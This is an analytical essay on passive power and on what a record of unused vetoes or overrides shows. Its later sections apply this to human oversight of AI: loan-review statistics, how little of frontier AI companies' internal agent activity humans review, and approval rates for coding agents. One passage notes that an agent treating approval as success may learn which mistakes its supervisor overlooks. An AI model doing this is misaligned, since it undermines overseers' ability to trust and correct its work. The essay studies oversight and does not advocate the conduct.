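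Writers on AI oversight disagree about whether willingness is part of an overseer's capability. Gaube and colleagues say it is, so by their definition the indifferent reviewer is less capable than the one who agrees. They built on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which treated willingness and capability separately. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists the 2024 paper's four requirements as causal power, knowledge, self-control and "fitting intentions", which means being motivated to do the job properly. By these requirements, the indifferent reviewer has the causal power to stop bad loans but lacks fitting intentions.

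Both accounts describe when oversight works, and by either one the unwilling reviewer's doesn't. In the older vocabulary, an unwilling person still counts as capable, which fits the choice view better. The difference may be small in practice. A bank using either list could see that better software wouldn't help the indifferent reviewer, and that the frightened one might start rejecting bad loans as soon as she had a different manager.

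## Getting what one wants without acting

The loan reviewer who agrees with every decision gets the outcomes she wants all year without rejecting anything. A customer who wants the bank to lend carefully also gets what he wants without acting. The reviewer may have power over the loans, but the customer has none because he has no say in the bank's lending. Political theorists disagree about harder cases, such as wealthy people whose governments look after their interests before they ask.

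### Luck and decisiveness

Brian Barry asked in an article whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund quote the article's definitions in *Power and Luck*. Luck is a person's chance of getting what she wants if she makes no effort, and decisiveness is how much making an effort improves that chance.

Suppose a town council has to decide whether to sell a park to a supermarket chain. If nobody tries to influence the council, there is a 70 percent chance it will keep the park. A neighbor who wants to keep it could raise that chance to 80 percent by organizing a petition. The chain could raise its chance of getting the land from 30 to 75 percent by hiring a good lawyer. The neighbor therefore has a luck of 0.7 and a decisiveness of 0.1, while the chain has a luck of 0.3 and a decisiveness of 0.45. The chain can improve its chances far more than the neighbor can,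 but the neighbor acting alone would still be slightly more likely to succeed (80 percent) than the chain acting alone (75 percent).

Barry's decisiveness is calculated by the same subtraction as Dahl's M, and luck is the number subtracted. Neither measures power, which for Barry depends on how much opposition a person could overcome. Dowding, who took up these ideas in the 1990s, points out that luck and decisiveness change whenever other people's preferences do, while power stays the same. If voters elect a council that values the park, the chain's luck falls, but it still has its money and its lawyer. In a foreign policy example from Lukes and Haglund, Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, which makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

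*Success versus decisiveness* (2004) applies Barry's idea to voting. A voter's chance of getting the result she voted for is her chance of being decisive plus her "luck", the chance that she is on the winning side and her vote made no difference. If every combination of votes is equally likely in the club that was deciding whether to buy a building, the secretary is decisive half the time and on the winning side three-quarters of the time, so her luck is 0.25.

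Now suppose the club can buy only if all three members agree. The secretary's vote is decisive when both of the others vote to buy, which happens a quarter of the time, whichever way she votes. If she wants the building, she gets it only in those cases, so her luck is 0. If she doesn't want it, she always gets her way, so her luck is 0.75. Her vote is equally decisive in both cases, but under this rule a person who likes things as they are will be satisfied four times as often as one who wants a change.

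This isn't quite luck in Barry's sense, because a secretary who votes has tried. The paper suggests that "irrelevance" might be a better word. Van den Brink and Steffen (2012), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, reserve "success" for the good result of an attempt and use "satisfaction" for any fulfilled desire. In their example, which they owe to Matthew Braham, a man who would like to be rich is satisfied, but hasn't succeeded at anything, when a seagull drops a diamond into his lap as he lies on a beach.

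### Systematic luck

Some people repeatedly get what they want without acting, for reasons that anyone can work out. Dowding calls this systematic luck. Members of some groups have it because of the way their society works, and he says it is closer to fortune or destiny than to chance.

Dowding's main example is capitalists. He draws on the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who argued that elections and short time horizons prevent any government from moving to a socialist economy. Business owners would therefore keep their businesses even if they never lobbied anyone. Similarly, Dowding says that property developers in some towns get their buildings because most residents want growth or will put up with it.

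Dowding accepts that capitalists may also be powerful. His test for power is whether they could respond if someone challenged their interests. If they couldn't, they were only lucky. He wants to avoid what he calls the blame fallacy, the assumption that when some people are powerless, other people must be stopping them from getting what they want. The hundred tenants in the earlier example pay a high rent because none of them has a reason to strike first. Their landlord benefits, but he may have done nothing to keep them disorganized.

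Lukes and Haglund think this account leaves out a great deal of power. Capitalists don't need to respond to a challenge in any political sense. They limit what politicians can do just by running their businesses, because a government's chances of reelection depend heavily on how capitalists behave. Lukes and Haglund also think "luck" explains nothing. Winning a lottery is luck, but when what happens matches a group's interests year after year, people want to know why. They point to the Scandinavian countries, which have a history of social democracy and differ from other capitalist countries in income distribution and welfare provision. Capitalists in both groups of countries are lucky by Dowding's standard, and the difference between the countries comes from political choices. Lukes and Haglund think that talking about luck makes such choices look like fate.

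Some of this criticism is about the word "luck". Dowding explains capitalists' success by the incentives of elected politicians, and he could call it something other than luck without changing his argument. Lukes and Haglund's better objection is that powerful people often create the collective action problems they benefit from. American law gives workers who try to form a union little protection against dismissal, and companies that break the law face mild penalties. President Reagan crushed the air traffic controllers' strike in the early 1980s.

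The same objection applies to the landlord. He is lucky that his tenants haven't organized, but one reason they haven't is his power to evict a small group of strikers, which he has never had to use. By Dowding's test, he has power over a strike of twenty tenants and none over a strike of sixty. This seems correct, but if we attributed the high rent only to luck, we would miss how his power over small strikes helps prevent large ones.

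The two sides also disagree about whether power requires doing anything. Dowding defines social power as the ability to change other people's incentives deliberately. Lukes and Haglund answer that failing to act can show power too, and cite the refusal of the United States under George W. Bush to ratify the Kyoto agreement on climate change. In *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, Dowding (2003) argues that his definitions produce fewer anomalies than Barry's and are a better basis for empirical research. He attributes the apparent willingness of dominated people to submit to luck. In 2021 Lukes was still arguing that the cause is more likely to be power, which sometimes works through inaction.

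Dowding's test seems too narrow in one respect. It measures what people could do if challenged, so a person who could do nothing counts as powerless, even if other people would carry out that person's wishes.

### Abizadeh's tests

In December 2025 Abizadeh published an argument that such a person can have power. He considers the capacity to get what one might want to be the core of an agent's power, so causing something isn't enough. A man who takes out his wallet to give money to a beggar, and is robbed as a result, has helped to cause the robbery without exercising any power. If he were an undercover police officer hoping to catch a known mugger, he would be exercising power by taking out his wallet, because he would want the mugger to try to rob him.

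Abizadeh calls this requirement the welcome test. After the event, we check whether the person favored the outcome, and before the event, whether the outcome would come about if the person favored it. The test used before the event applies to people who dislike having a power, as Mill did, because it depends only on what would happen if they favored the outcome.

Active power, which Abizadeh calls agential, must meet two more conditions. The outcome must come about through the person's intentional actions, and the fact that she favors it must help explain why she acted as she did. Abizadeh calls the second condition the linkage test, and it matters mainly for side effects. In his example, a film producer uses his control over careers to coerce women into sex. Women in the industry come to fear him and defer to his artistic judgment, and years later a court sends him to prison. He intended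 neither the deference nor the imprisonment. Abizadeh counts the deference as an effect of the producer's power because he liked it, and liked it out of the same general wish to subordinate women that led him to coerce them. The producer also caused his own imprisonment, but it doesn't count as an effect of his power because he didn't want it.

Passive power has to pass only the welcome test. Abizadeh calls it elicitory power because people who have it elicit outcomes instead of bringing them about by acting. When they have it because of their position in a society, he calls it structural. Such power need not be sinister. In a society where people reliably give up their seats to anyone in physical difficulty, everyone has the power to get a seat when they need one, without having to demand it.

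### Standing by

Standby control lies between acting and merely benefiting. A person with standby control watches a process and is ready to step in if it goes wrong. Abizadeh illustrates this with an example based on one of Alvin Goldman's. A farmer has a machine that can make rain on a dry day but can't stop rain on a wet one. She needs rain today and intends to switch the machine on if none falls. It rains naturally, so she leaves the machine off.

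Abizadeh says that the farmer ensured the rain, and exercised power in doing so, even though she didn't cause it. Suppose it rains by itself on three days out of ten. In Barry's terms, the farmer with her machine has a luck of 0.3 and a decisiveness of 0.7, so she gets rain whenever she wants it. Her neighbor, who has no machine, has the same luck but a decisiveness of 0. Today they both have wet fields, and they differ only in what would have happened if the sky had been clear.

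Philosophers also call standby control invigilation, the British word for supervising an exam. Abizadeh cites the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who applied the idea to people. In Pettit's view, someone who watches another person's choices, ready to interfere if they go the wrong way, controls those choices even while leaving them alone. A husband who lets his wife spend her money as she likes, but would stop her if he disapproved, already controls how she spends it.

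Abizadeh argues that someone who merely watches can still be acting, which answers the objection that she has done nothing and so can't have exercised power. The example is two assassins who want the same man dead. One plans to kill him by three in the morning. The other doubts his rival's competence, so he keeps watch and intends to shoot at three if the man is still alive. The rival succeeds, and the watcher holds his fire. Abizadeh argues that holding his fire was an intentional action because it carried out his intention to shoot if the rival failed and hold back if he didn't. Alvarez's silent ambassador, who prevented an incident by choosing not to speak, is a similar case.

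The objector can also say that the farmer could not have ensured that she herself made it rain. Abizadeh agrees, but says the farmer only wanted rain and didn't care where it came from. If the watching assassin had wanted to kill the man personally, he would have failed when his rival succeeded.

The reply about intentional action is convincing for the assassin, who stays up all night with a gun, but less so for a farmer who makes up her mind at breakfast, notices the clouds and gives the matter no further thought. The farmer ensured the result because on a dry day she would have noticed the lack of rain, gone to the machine and found that it worked, and it matters little whether we say that she exercised her power or only had it. If a mouse had chewed through the cable during the night, she would have ensured nothing, though she would have had the same intention and been just as idle.

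### The godfather who says nothing

Abizadeh's main example of passive power is a mafia godfather who, unlike the farmer, has no plan, because he doesn't know that a police officer is building a case against him. If he knew, he would want the officer dead. His henchmen understand his aims well enough to work this out, and they kill the officer without telling the godfather about the threat. They would also act on any other wish they thought he had.

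This passes both versions of the welcome test, although the godfather has neither acted nor formed an intention. Abizadeh thinks the godfather is plainly powerful, perhaps more so than a boss who has to plead with and bribe people. The godfather may also prefer this, because it saves him effort and lets him truthfully say that he gave no order.

The henchmen's motive matters to the argument. In one version, the godfather is vengeful, and they fear what he will do if they let him down. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust their behavior to how they expect a powerful person to react, so that person may never have to react. A researcher looking for the godfather's orders would find none, because fear of him had made commands unnecessary.

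Critics can argue that the vengeful godfather has only active power. Dowding's version of the objection is that henchmen fear a man because of the reputation he has built through his past actions. Abizadeh answers that the godfather exercised active power when he built the reputation, but isn't exercising it now. People also don't always need a reputation to get what they want without acting. Abizadeh imagines the owner of a giant corporation who would move it abroad if taxes went up, purely to protect his profits. The government keeps taxes low to avoid an economic disaster. It can predict what he would do without knowing anything about his past, because any owner in his position would do the same.

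The godfather might instead have a settled intention to punish any henchman who fails him. Abizadeh concedes that the godfather would then be exercising standby control, which is active. But a godfather might be the kind of man who takes revenge without ever having considered what he would do if his men failed him.

The philosopher David Estlund suggested to Abizadeh that active power could be extended to cover actions the godfather would take but hasn't. Abizadeh rejects this because the henchmen would obey just as promptly if the godfather were unable to take revenge, provided they believed he could. This is a good answer, but it also shows that anticipated reactions are a weak source of power because they depend on what other people believe. If the corporation's owner secretly stopped caring about taxes, the government would go on keeping them low, and he would be getting an outcome that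 no longer depended on his wishes. His passive power extends only to changes of mind that the government could detect.

In two other versions, the godfather can't punish anyone, and the henchmen know it. The figurehead's men serve him because rival gangs would destroy them if he fell, and because guessing what he wants is a convenient way to coordinate. The old godfather has no rivals left and can't get out of bed, but his men have anticipated his wishes for so long that they can't imagine living any other way. Neither man's power comes from anything he might do to his henchmen, so the objections about revenge don't apply.

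Abizadeh also compares two people in a society where others are quick to notice and satisfy the wishes of anyone with light skin. One has light skin. The other has somewhat darker skin and buys a cream to lighten it, after which people treat him just as well. He has exercised active power to get this treatment. Abizadeh finds it strange to credit him with power but deny it to the person he is imitating, who gets the same treatment without effort.

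This comparison isn't enough by itself. A farmer who pumps water onto a dry field imitates what rain does for a farmer in a wetter valley, and nobody thinks the second farmer has power over the rain. Abizadeh could answer that rain doesn't respond to what anyone wants, while the people in his example pay attention to what the light-skinned person wants and would treat her differently if she wanted something different. That seems to be the real reason to think she has power.

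### If the person wanted something else

Abizadeh uses two more examples to distinguish passive power from merely benefiting. In one, a neighbor happens to splash water on your dry garden. You are glad, but you would have got the water whether you wanted it or not. If she had watered it to win your favor, because of your standing in the community, your wishes would have made a difference and you would have had some power over what she did.

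The other example shows that even a perfectly reliable benefit need not be a sign of power. A city's clean water system will need no maintenance during a resident's lifetime, so she gets the clean water she wants every day. But if she began to want kombucha, a fermented tea, she would still get water. Abizadeh concludes that she benefits systematically but has no power over what comes out of the tap.

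To apply the welcome test, we have to ask both whether the resident would get clean water if she wanted it and what would happen if she wanted something else. If we ask only the first question, she seems to pass. Abizadeh requires both, since he says that outcomes must vary systematically with the person's preferences. He applies this requirement to a range of occasions, and the example of the rainmaking farmer shows why. On a rainy day, the farmer would have got rain even if she had wanted sunshine, but on a dry day she gets whichever she wants.

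The requirement is harder to apply to Abizadeh's most controversial case, the owner of a small business who can't move. Hundreds of other small businesses in the area would leave if taxes went up, so the government keeps taxes low. This owner also wants low taxes, but for family reasons he would have to stay whatever the rate. Neither his wishes nor anything he might do influences the government. Abizadeh still says that the owner has passive power.

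He argues that if the owner's preferences changed, taxes would change to match. Suppose profits came to depend on well-educated workers, and only higher taxes could pay for their education. All the small business owners would then want higher taxes, including the one who can't move. The government would raise taxes to keep the others from leaving, and the owner who can't move would again get what he wanted.

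But his preference has changed along with everyone else's. Suppose instead that he alone changes his mind, after reading a book about child poverty, and would now gladly pay more. The government will keep taxes where they are, because the mobile owners still want them low. By this test, he does no better than the resident who wants kombucha. The old godfather passes both tests, since his henchmen would notice if he alone began to want something different.

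It seems better to change only the one person's preference, because otherwise we find power in too many places. Most people who commute by train want one at eight in the morning, because they start work at nine. If offices began to open at ten, they would all want a train at nine, and the railway would probably provide one. It would be odd to conclude that each commuter has power over the timetable. Abizadeh could reply that a business owner has a position in a social structure, but a commuter with a job has one too.

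Abizadeh's own account of why passive power matters counts against him here. Like Morriss, he thinks people want to know who has power partly so that they can influence those people. He adds that it can be worth changing the preferences of someone with passive power, since outcomes will then change too. This is true of the godfather. If the police officer's sister could persuade the godfather to want her brother alive, and the henchmen realized it, she would save her brother's life. But if an anti-poverty campaigner persuaded the immobile owner to favor higher taxes, the outcome would not change. Abizadeh also suspects that it is wrong to resent someone whose power comes only from sharing other people's preferences, though he thinks we might still ask such a person to help prevent the harm.

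Barry would probably have called the immobile owner lucky, because this owner benefits from what the mobile owners would do. He wanted to distinguish people who do well by exercising power from "passive beneficiaries of the activities of others". The old godfather is a harder case for him. By Barry's definitions, the godfather has a luck of 1, because he gets what he wants without trying. He seems to have little power over his henchmen, because he couldn't overcome them if they turned against him. A park lover whose council was never going to sell the park also has a luck of 1, but hers would fall to 0 if she began to want a supermarket, while the godfather's would stay at 1 whatever he wanted, within the limits of what his men could do. Barry's measure misses this difference because it considers only what each of them wants now, so calling the godfather merely lucky leaves out the most important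 fact about him.

Dowding might find the godfather easier to accept. In a 2021 reply to commentators, he equates people's power with their resources. He had earlier counted reputation as a resource, so he could say the same of the godfather's standing with his men. The immobile owner has nothing that would make a government hesitate, so Dowding would presumably call him systematically lucky.

Barry and Dowding disagree about business owners as a group. In *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, Barry (2003) argues that capitalists collectively have power over governments, as consumers collectively have power over producers, and that only arbitrary limits on the concept of power could exclude this. He finds it ironic that Dowding accepts the collective power of voters over governments, which Barry considers by far the most tenuous of these claims.

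The owners can put pressure on a government without any agreement among themselves because, unlike a tenant who strikes alone, an owner who moves alone to escape a tax gains by it. This answers a possible objection to Barry, that the owners have no way of acting together. But the pressure depends on each owner gaining by moving alone, which limits what they can get. If they all began to want a cleaner river, even at some cost to their profits, none of them would gain by moving alone, and the government could ignore their wishes until they organized.

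## What a record of non-use shows

In the late 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair business practices, had a reputation for doing as it pleased. Congress could cut its budget or its powers, but had rarely punished it. In September 1979, senators criticized the agency at public hearings. Over the next two years Congress halted the agency's most controversial investigations and its best-known attempt at rulemaking, which concerned television advertising to children. According to a 1982 article on the Cato Institute's website, one senator called the hearings and the planned sanctions "shock therapy for bureaucrats", and many people thought Congress had acted late.

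### Congress and its agencies

A lack of sanctions is consistent with Congress having either complete control over the FTC or none. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (Weingast and Moran, 1983) uses this point to dispute part of the usual reading of these events, that Congress left the agency without control for years before finally intervening. We would expect few sanctions if Congress had no control, because nobody would be trying to impose any. We would also expect few if it had complete control, because commissioners who know what the senators on their oversight subcommittee will punish can avoid doing it.

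Weingast and Moran looked at whether the FTC's decisions changed when the legislators' wishes did, since counting sanctions more carefully would not have helped. If the subcommittee controls the FTC, a subcommittee with different views should soon get different cases, even if it never punishes anyone. If the FTC does as it likes, the mix of cases should stay the same or change for the agency's own reasons. Weingast and Moran tested these two theories against each other and found substantial evidence of systematic congressional influence on the FTC's decisions.

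This also gave them a different account of 1979. Several senators who had encouraged the FTC's activism had left the subcommittee in the preceding years, and their successors disliked that activism. The agency was still pursuing cases that would have pleased the old members. On this account, Congress imposed the sanctions during an unusual lapse in its control, after years of close control without any. A researcher who measured congressional power by the number of sanctions would have wrongly concluded that Congress had more control in 1979 than in those earlier years.

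In a 1987 reply to Weingast and Moran, the political scientist Terry Moe argued that they had said a lot about what legislators want and too little about how legislators would get an agency to do it. He said they had also neglected the president, who nominates the commissioners, and the agency's own leaders and staff. Moe and Jonathan Bendor had already described agencies as part of a larger system, in which they deal continually with politicians and interest groups (Bendor and Moe 1985). In their view, scholars still disagreed about how much discretion agencies have and how much influence politicians and interest groups each have.

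This is a serious objection to the evidence from agreement. Suppose voters come to want more consumer protection. They elect senators and a president who favor it, and the president appoints an activist chairman. The FTC's cases would then follow the subcommittee's views closely even if the subcommittee had no influence. In Barry's terms, the senators would be lucky. To tell this luck apart from control, a researcher would need a period when the subcommittee changed but the president and the public didn't, or would at least have to allow for those other influences.

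Weingast and Moran may have overrated Congress, as Moe argues, but they were right that the rarity of sanctions is not evidence of congressional weakness unless we also know how often the agency did something the senators wanted to punish.

### Presidents who seldom veto

The president's veto raises the same problem, but the effect of an unused power is easier to see there. In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), the political scientist Charles Cameron counted 434 vetoes among the roughly 17,000 public bills that Congress sent to presidents between 1945 and 1992, or about 2.5 percent. The veto rate was much higher for major bills when the other party controlled Congress, but even then presidents signed most of them.

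A small example shows why we can learn so little about the veto power by counting vetoes. Suppose a program gets $100 million a year, and Congress wants to give it $200 million but lacks the two-thirds majority to override a veto. The president wants the program to get $130 million and judges any other figure by how far it is from that. If he vetoes a bill, spending stays at $100 million, which is $30 million away from what he wants, so he will sign any bill up to $160 million. If Congress knows this, it passes a bill for $160 million and he signs it.

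If the president had no veto, Congress would pass a bill for $200 million. The record contains no vetoes either way, but the veto power changes the bill's amount by $40 million.

In this example, the president vetoes a bill only if Congress misjudges what he will accept. Congress might send him a bill for $180 million, thinking he would sign it, and come back with $160 million after he vetoes it. Cameron's explanation of real vetoes relies heavily on this kind of uncertainty, and he found that Congress often made concessions when it passed a vetoed bill again. A president who vetoes many bills may therefore have the same power as one who vetoes few, but face a Congress that is worse at predicting what he will accept.

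The missing vetoes leave a trace in the bills. Someone who knew that Congress wanted $200 million could infer from a bill for $160 million that something was holding it back. The loan reviewer's case would be equivalent if the system had changed its decisions because of what she was likely to reject. An ordinary scoring model that gets no feedback from her decisions will leave no such trace, so her approvals are the only evidence available.

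Some AI systems do adapt to the people who approve their work, which creates another ambiguity. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that an agent that treats approval as success will check its work against a model of what its supervisor accepts rather than against the task. If rejections then become rare, the agent may be doing better work, or it may have learned which mistakes its supervisor doesn't notice. The president in the example doesn't have this problem because he can read the number in the bill.

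### What ten thousand approvals are worth as evidence

If the loan system doesn't adapt to the reviewer, the value of her record depends on how many bad decisions reached her, and we can calculate it. Let *r* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, and *c* the share of wrong decisions that she stops, which means that she notices them, rejects them and has her rejection honored. Assume that she never rejects a sound decision, and that mistakes occur independently of one another. The chance that she makes no overrides in *n* decisions is then

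(1 − *rc*)^*n*.

Now compare a good reviewer, who stops 90 percent of wrong decisions, with a poor one, who stops 5 percent. Both see 10,000 decisions.

| | 0.1% of decisions are wrong | 0.001% of decisions are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions expected | 10 | 0.1 |
| Overrides expected from the good reviewer | 9 | 0.09 |
| Overrides expected from the poor reviewer | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Chance that the good reviewer makes none | 0.012% | 91.4% |
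| Chance that the poor reviewer makes none | 60.7% | 99.5% |
| How strongly a record of none favors the poor reviewer | About 4,900 to 1 | 1.09 to 1 |

The last row is a likelihood ratio, the chance of the record if the reviewer is poor divided by its chance if she is good. It measures how far the record should change our minds. Suppose her manager began the year thinking she was 99 times as likely to be good as poor. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, the year without an override should leave him thinking she is about 50 times as likely to be poor as good. If only one in a hundred thousand is wrong, he should still think she is about 91 times as likely to be good as poor.

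The same ten thousand approvals can be damning evidence or almost worthless, regardless of the reviewer, because the strength of the evidence depends on the expected number of mistakes, *n* times *r*. With the more accurate system, the bank would need a million decisions to get evidence as strong as the less accurate one provides in ten thousand.

In practice the bank may not know how accurate its system is, which makes the evidence much weaker. Suppose it considers the two error rates in the table equally likely, and a good reviewer as likely as a poor one. A year without overrides is very unlikely only if the system is inaccurate *and* the reviewer is good. The other three combinations all fit it quite well. The bank should therefore conclude that the reviewer is poor by odds of only about 1.75 to 1. It would learn more about the software than about her, since the probability that the system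 is the accurate one rises from 50 to about 76 percent.

Everyone involved can read a record with no overrides as support for what they already thought. A vendor can say that there were no overrides because the product doesn't make mistakes, and a critic can say that nobody was checking it. The override rate can't settle their disagreement, which is about the error rate.

The 4,900 to 1 ratio also depends on the assumption that mistakes are independent. A person who makes ten mistakes in a year usually makes several different ones, but software may make the same mistake ten times. Suppose all ten bad decisions come from one faulty data field, and a reviewer who understands the field would stop all of them while one who doesn't would stop none. A good reviewer who understands 90 percent of such faults has a 10 percent chance of missing this one, and a poor reviewer who understands 5 percent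 has a 95 percent chance. A record of no overrides is then only 9.5 times as likely with the poor reviewer as with the good one, rather than 4,900 times.

False alarms also add overrides to the log. If a reviewer mistakenly rejects one sound decision in a thousand, she will make about ten overrides a year however good or bad she is at finding real mistakes. A log with ten overrides would show that her rejections go through, but it wouldn't show that she had stopped a single bad loan decision unless somebody checked the ones she had rejected.

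Where the bank does know the error rate, it can draw a useful conclusion from the absence of overrides. If it expects ten wrong decisions of different kinds and she overrides none, it can be 95 percent confident that she stops fewer than about 30 percent of them. This figure describes the whole arrangement, so the bank can't tell from it whether she fails to notice the mistakes, notices them and keeps quiet, or rejects them and the staff push the loans through anyway. A log of her attempted rejections would distinguish the last case from the other two, so it is worth keeping even if the bank already logs the decisions it reversed.

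### Use and capacity in bits

Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, has separate measures for how much someone's choices affected an outcome and how much they could have affected it. Both are measured in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Treat the reviewer's choice in each case as a message with two possible values, veto or no veto, and the fate of the loan decision as what comes out at the other end. *Mutual information* is how much knowing her choice reduces our uncertainty about the outcome, given how often she makes each choice. If *X* is the choice and *Y* is the outcome,

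I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*),

where H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know her choice and H(*Y* | *X*) is what remains afterward. When an event has probability *p*, the uncertainty about whether it happens is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is 1 bit when *p* is one half and 0 when the event is certain or impossible.

*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that she could produce by varying how often she makes each choice. AI researchers also call it *empowerment*, the name that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv gave in 2005 to the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses. A robot that can reach any of four positions has an empowerment of 2 bits, and one that has backed into a corner and can reach only two has 1 bit, whether or not either robot moves.

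A veto that always works has a capacity of 1 bit per case, which the reviewer would reach by vetoing half of the decisions. If she vetoes one in 1,000, the outcome is nearly always the same, so there is little uncertainty for her choice to remove, and the mutual information is

−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits.

If the bank obeys a veto only half the time, her choice no longer determines the outcome. When she vetoes a share *q* of the decisions, the bank stops a share *q*/2. Each veto leaves one bit of uncertainty about what the bank will do, so the mutual information is the uncertainty of an event with probability *q*/2, minus *q*. It is greatest when *q* is 0.4, at 0.72 − 0.4 = 0.32 bits.

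| The veto | Capacity per case | Mutual information per case |
|---|---|---|
| Always works; she vetoes half of the decisions | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Always works; she vetoes one in 1,000 | 1 bit | 0.011 bits |
| Always works; she never vetoes | 1 bit | 0 |
| The bank obeys it half the time; she vetoes one in 1,000 | 0.32 bits | 0.005 bits |
| Disconnected; however often she vetoes | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column gives the same result for a working veto that she never uses and for one that nobody has connected. Anyone who used mutual information to measure her power would therefore commit the exercise fallacy. Capacity avoids this error. It also meets Braham and Holler's requirement that a measure of someone's power leave out her own preferences, because it depends on all the ways she might choose rather than on how she does choose.

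Capacity is close to Dahl's M, but they can differ. M is 1 for the working veto, 0.5 for the veto that the bank obeys half the time, and 0 for the disconnected veto. The unreliable veto therefore has half the working veto's M but only about a third of its capacity. The two measures differ most when the bank stops every loan decision the reviewer approves and carries out every one she vetoes. M is then −1, but the capacity is a full bit because the outcome still depends entirely on her. This makes sense if she knows what the bank is doing, because she can then get the result she wants by asking for the opposite.

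If she doesn't know, she is in Maisy's position with the safe, but her capacity is the same. Her capacity also doesn't depend on whether she can tell a bad loan decision from a good one. A reviewer who decided each file by tossing a coin would use the full bit of capacity, and over the year she would stop about five thousand decisions, nearly all of them sound.

We can account for what a reviewer knows by instead measuring the mutual information between whether a decision is *wrong* and whether it gets stopped. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, a perfect reviewer would score about 0.0114 bits per case. The reviewer who stops 90 percent of the errors scores about 0.0099, the one who stops 5 percent scores about 0.0005, and the coin tosser scores 0. This ranking is sensible, but the figures are tiny because errors are rare, and nobody can calculate them without knowing which decisions were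 wrong.

As with Dahl's M, nobody can estimate capacity from a year without vetoes, so someone has to find out by other means whether a veto would take effect.

### How much people at AI companies review

The imaginary reviewer sees every decision, but people inside the companies that build the most advanced AI look at very little of what the AI agents there do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, estimates that humans review less than 0.01 percent of the agents' internal activity. Automated monitors, which are themselves AI systems, check most of the rest.

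The estimate comes from figures that the companies chose to publish. OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents implies that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 trajectories (full logs of what an agent did on a task) went to a human.

Anthropic doesn't publish its weekly number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate it. The company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand, so the total must be 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of these a week, or at most one in a million. The flagging rate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and covers only its most-used internal platform. The figure of 50 comes from the company's risk report for August 2026. According to a blog post about that report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*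 (2026), a further automated stage filters out false positives before the remaining cases reach the company's researchers, and monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents.

These percentages are a weaker measure of control than they seem. Suppose that 75 of 75 million transcripts in some week contain serious misbehavior. If people read 50 transcripts at random, they would have about a one in 20,000 chance of seeing any of it. If perfect filters chose the 50, all of them would be serious cases. Humans review the same share either way, so the quality of the filtering matters far more than the share.

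Fifty a week is also a measure of exercise, since it counts the transcripts people read rather than the number they could read. Pistillo and colleagues conflate the two when they consider an incident that sets off 5,000 flags. They say that clearing the backlog at 50 a week could take years (it would take 100 weeks). They concede in a note that a company could probably speed up in an emergency, though it isn't clear by how much. The weekly count therefore doesn't show that reviewers couldn't keep up with a surge, but the worry is still reasonable because there are few reviewers and an agent can do a lot of damage in an afternoon.

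An occasion when somebody stepped in is more informative. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. Unlike a record of non-use, however long, this incident shows that the whole process could work, from flag to shutdown, and roughly how long it took.

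*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from its exercise. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to achieve oversight, and includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. *Oversight achieved* is how much oversight people carry out, and *oversight demand* is how much the work needs. Chan and colleagues note that an organization can have the capacity and not use it, for example because of the cost or through negligence. They care most about the gap between oversight demand and oversight achieved.

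They are right to compare demand with what people do when the aim is to prevent harm, because an audit that never took place makes nobody safer. But on their definition, reviewing something counts as oversight whether or not the reviewer rejects it, so an override rate is no better a measure of how much oversight took place than of the capacity for it.

### Approval rates in public offices and coding tools

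Where people do see each decision, they usually accept it. Poland's employment offices once used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, and the digital rights group Panoptykon reported in 2015 that they did so in 0.58 percent of cases. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer more of it. The Eticas Foundation found in a 2022 audit that officers kept its score in 95 percent of cases.

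Such figures depend on both how often the software is wrong and how often staff correct its mistakes, so critics who cite them as proof that the human is a rubber stamp should be more cautious. If the Polish staff never changed a correct result, then the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors they corrected was 0.0058. The software could have been wrong in 1 percent of cases, with staff correcting 58 percent of its mistakes, or wrong in 10 percent of cases, with staff correcting 5.8 percent. Both fit the figure equally well. The second seems more likely to me because sorting people by how much help they need is difficult, but that is a judgment about the software that the 0.58 percent figure can't confirm.

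The numbers are similar for coding agents, which ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving requests stop paying attention to them. It also reports that experienced developers tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. A high approval rate could result from fatigue or from an agent that mostly asks to do harmless things.

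People can intervene more often even as they approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for trouble, which is standby control. Someone who saw only the approvals would conclude instead that they were giving up control. The higher interruption rate doesn't prove that experienced users caught more of the agent's mistakes, since an agent that runs unchecked may also give people more to interrupt.

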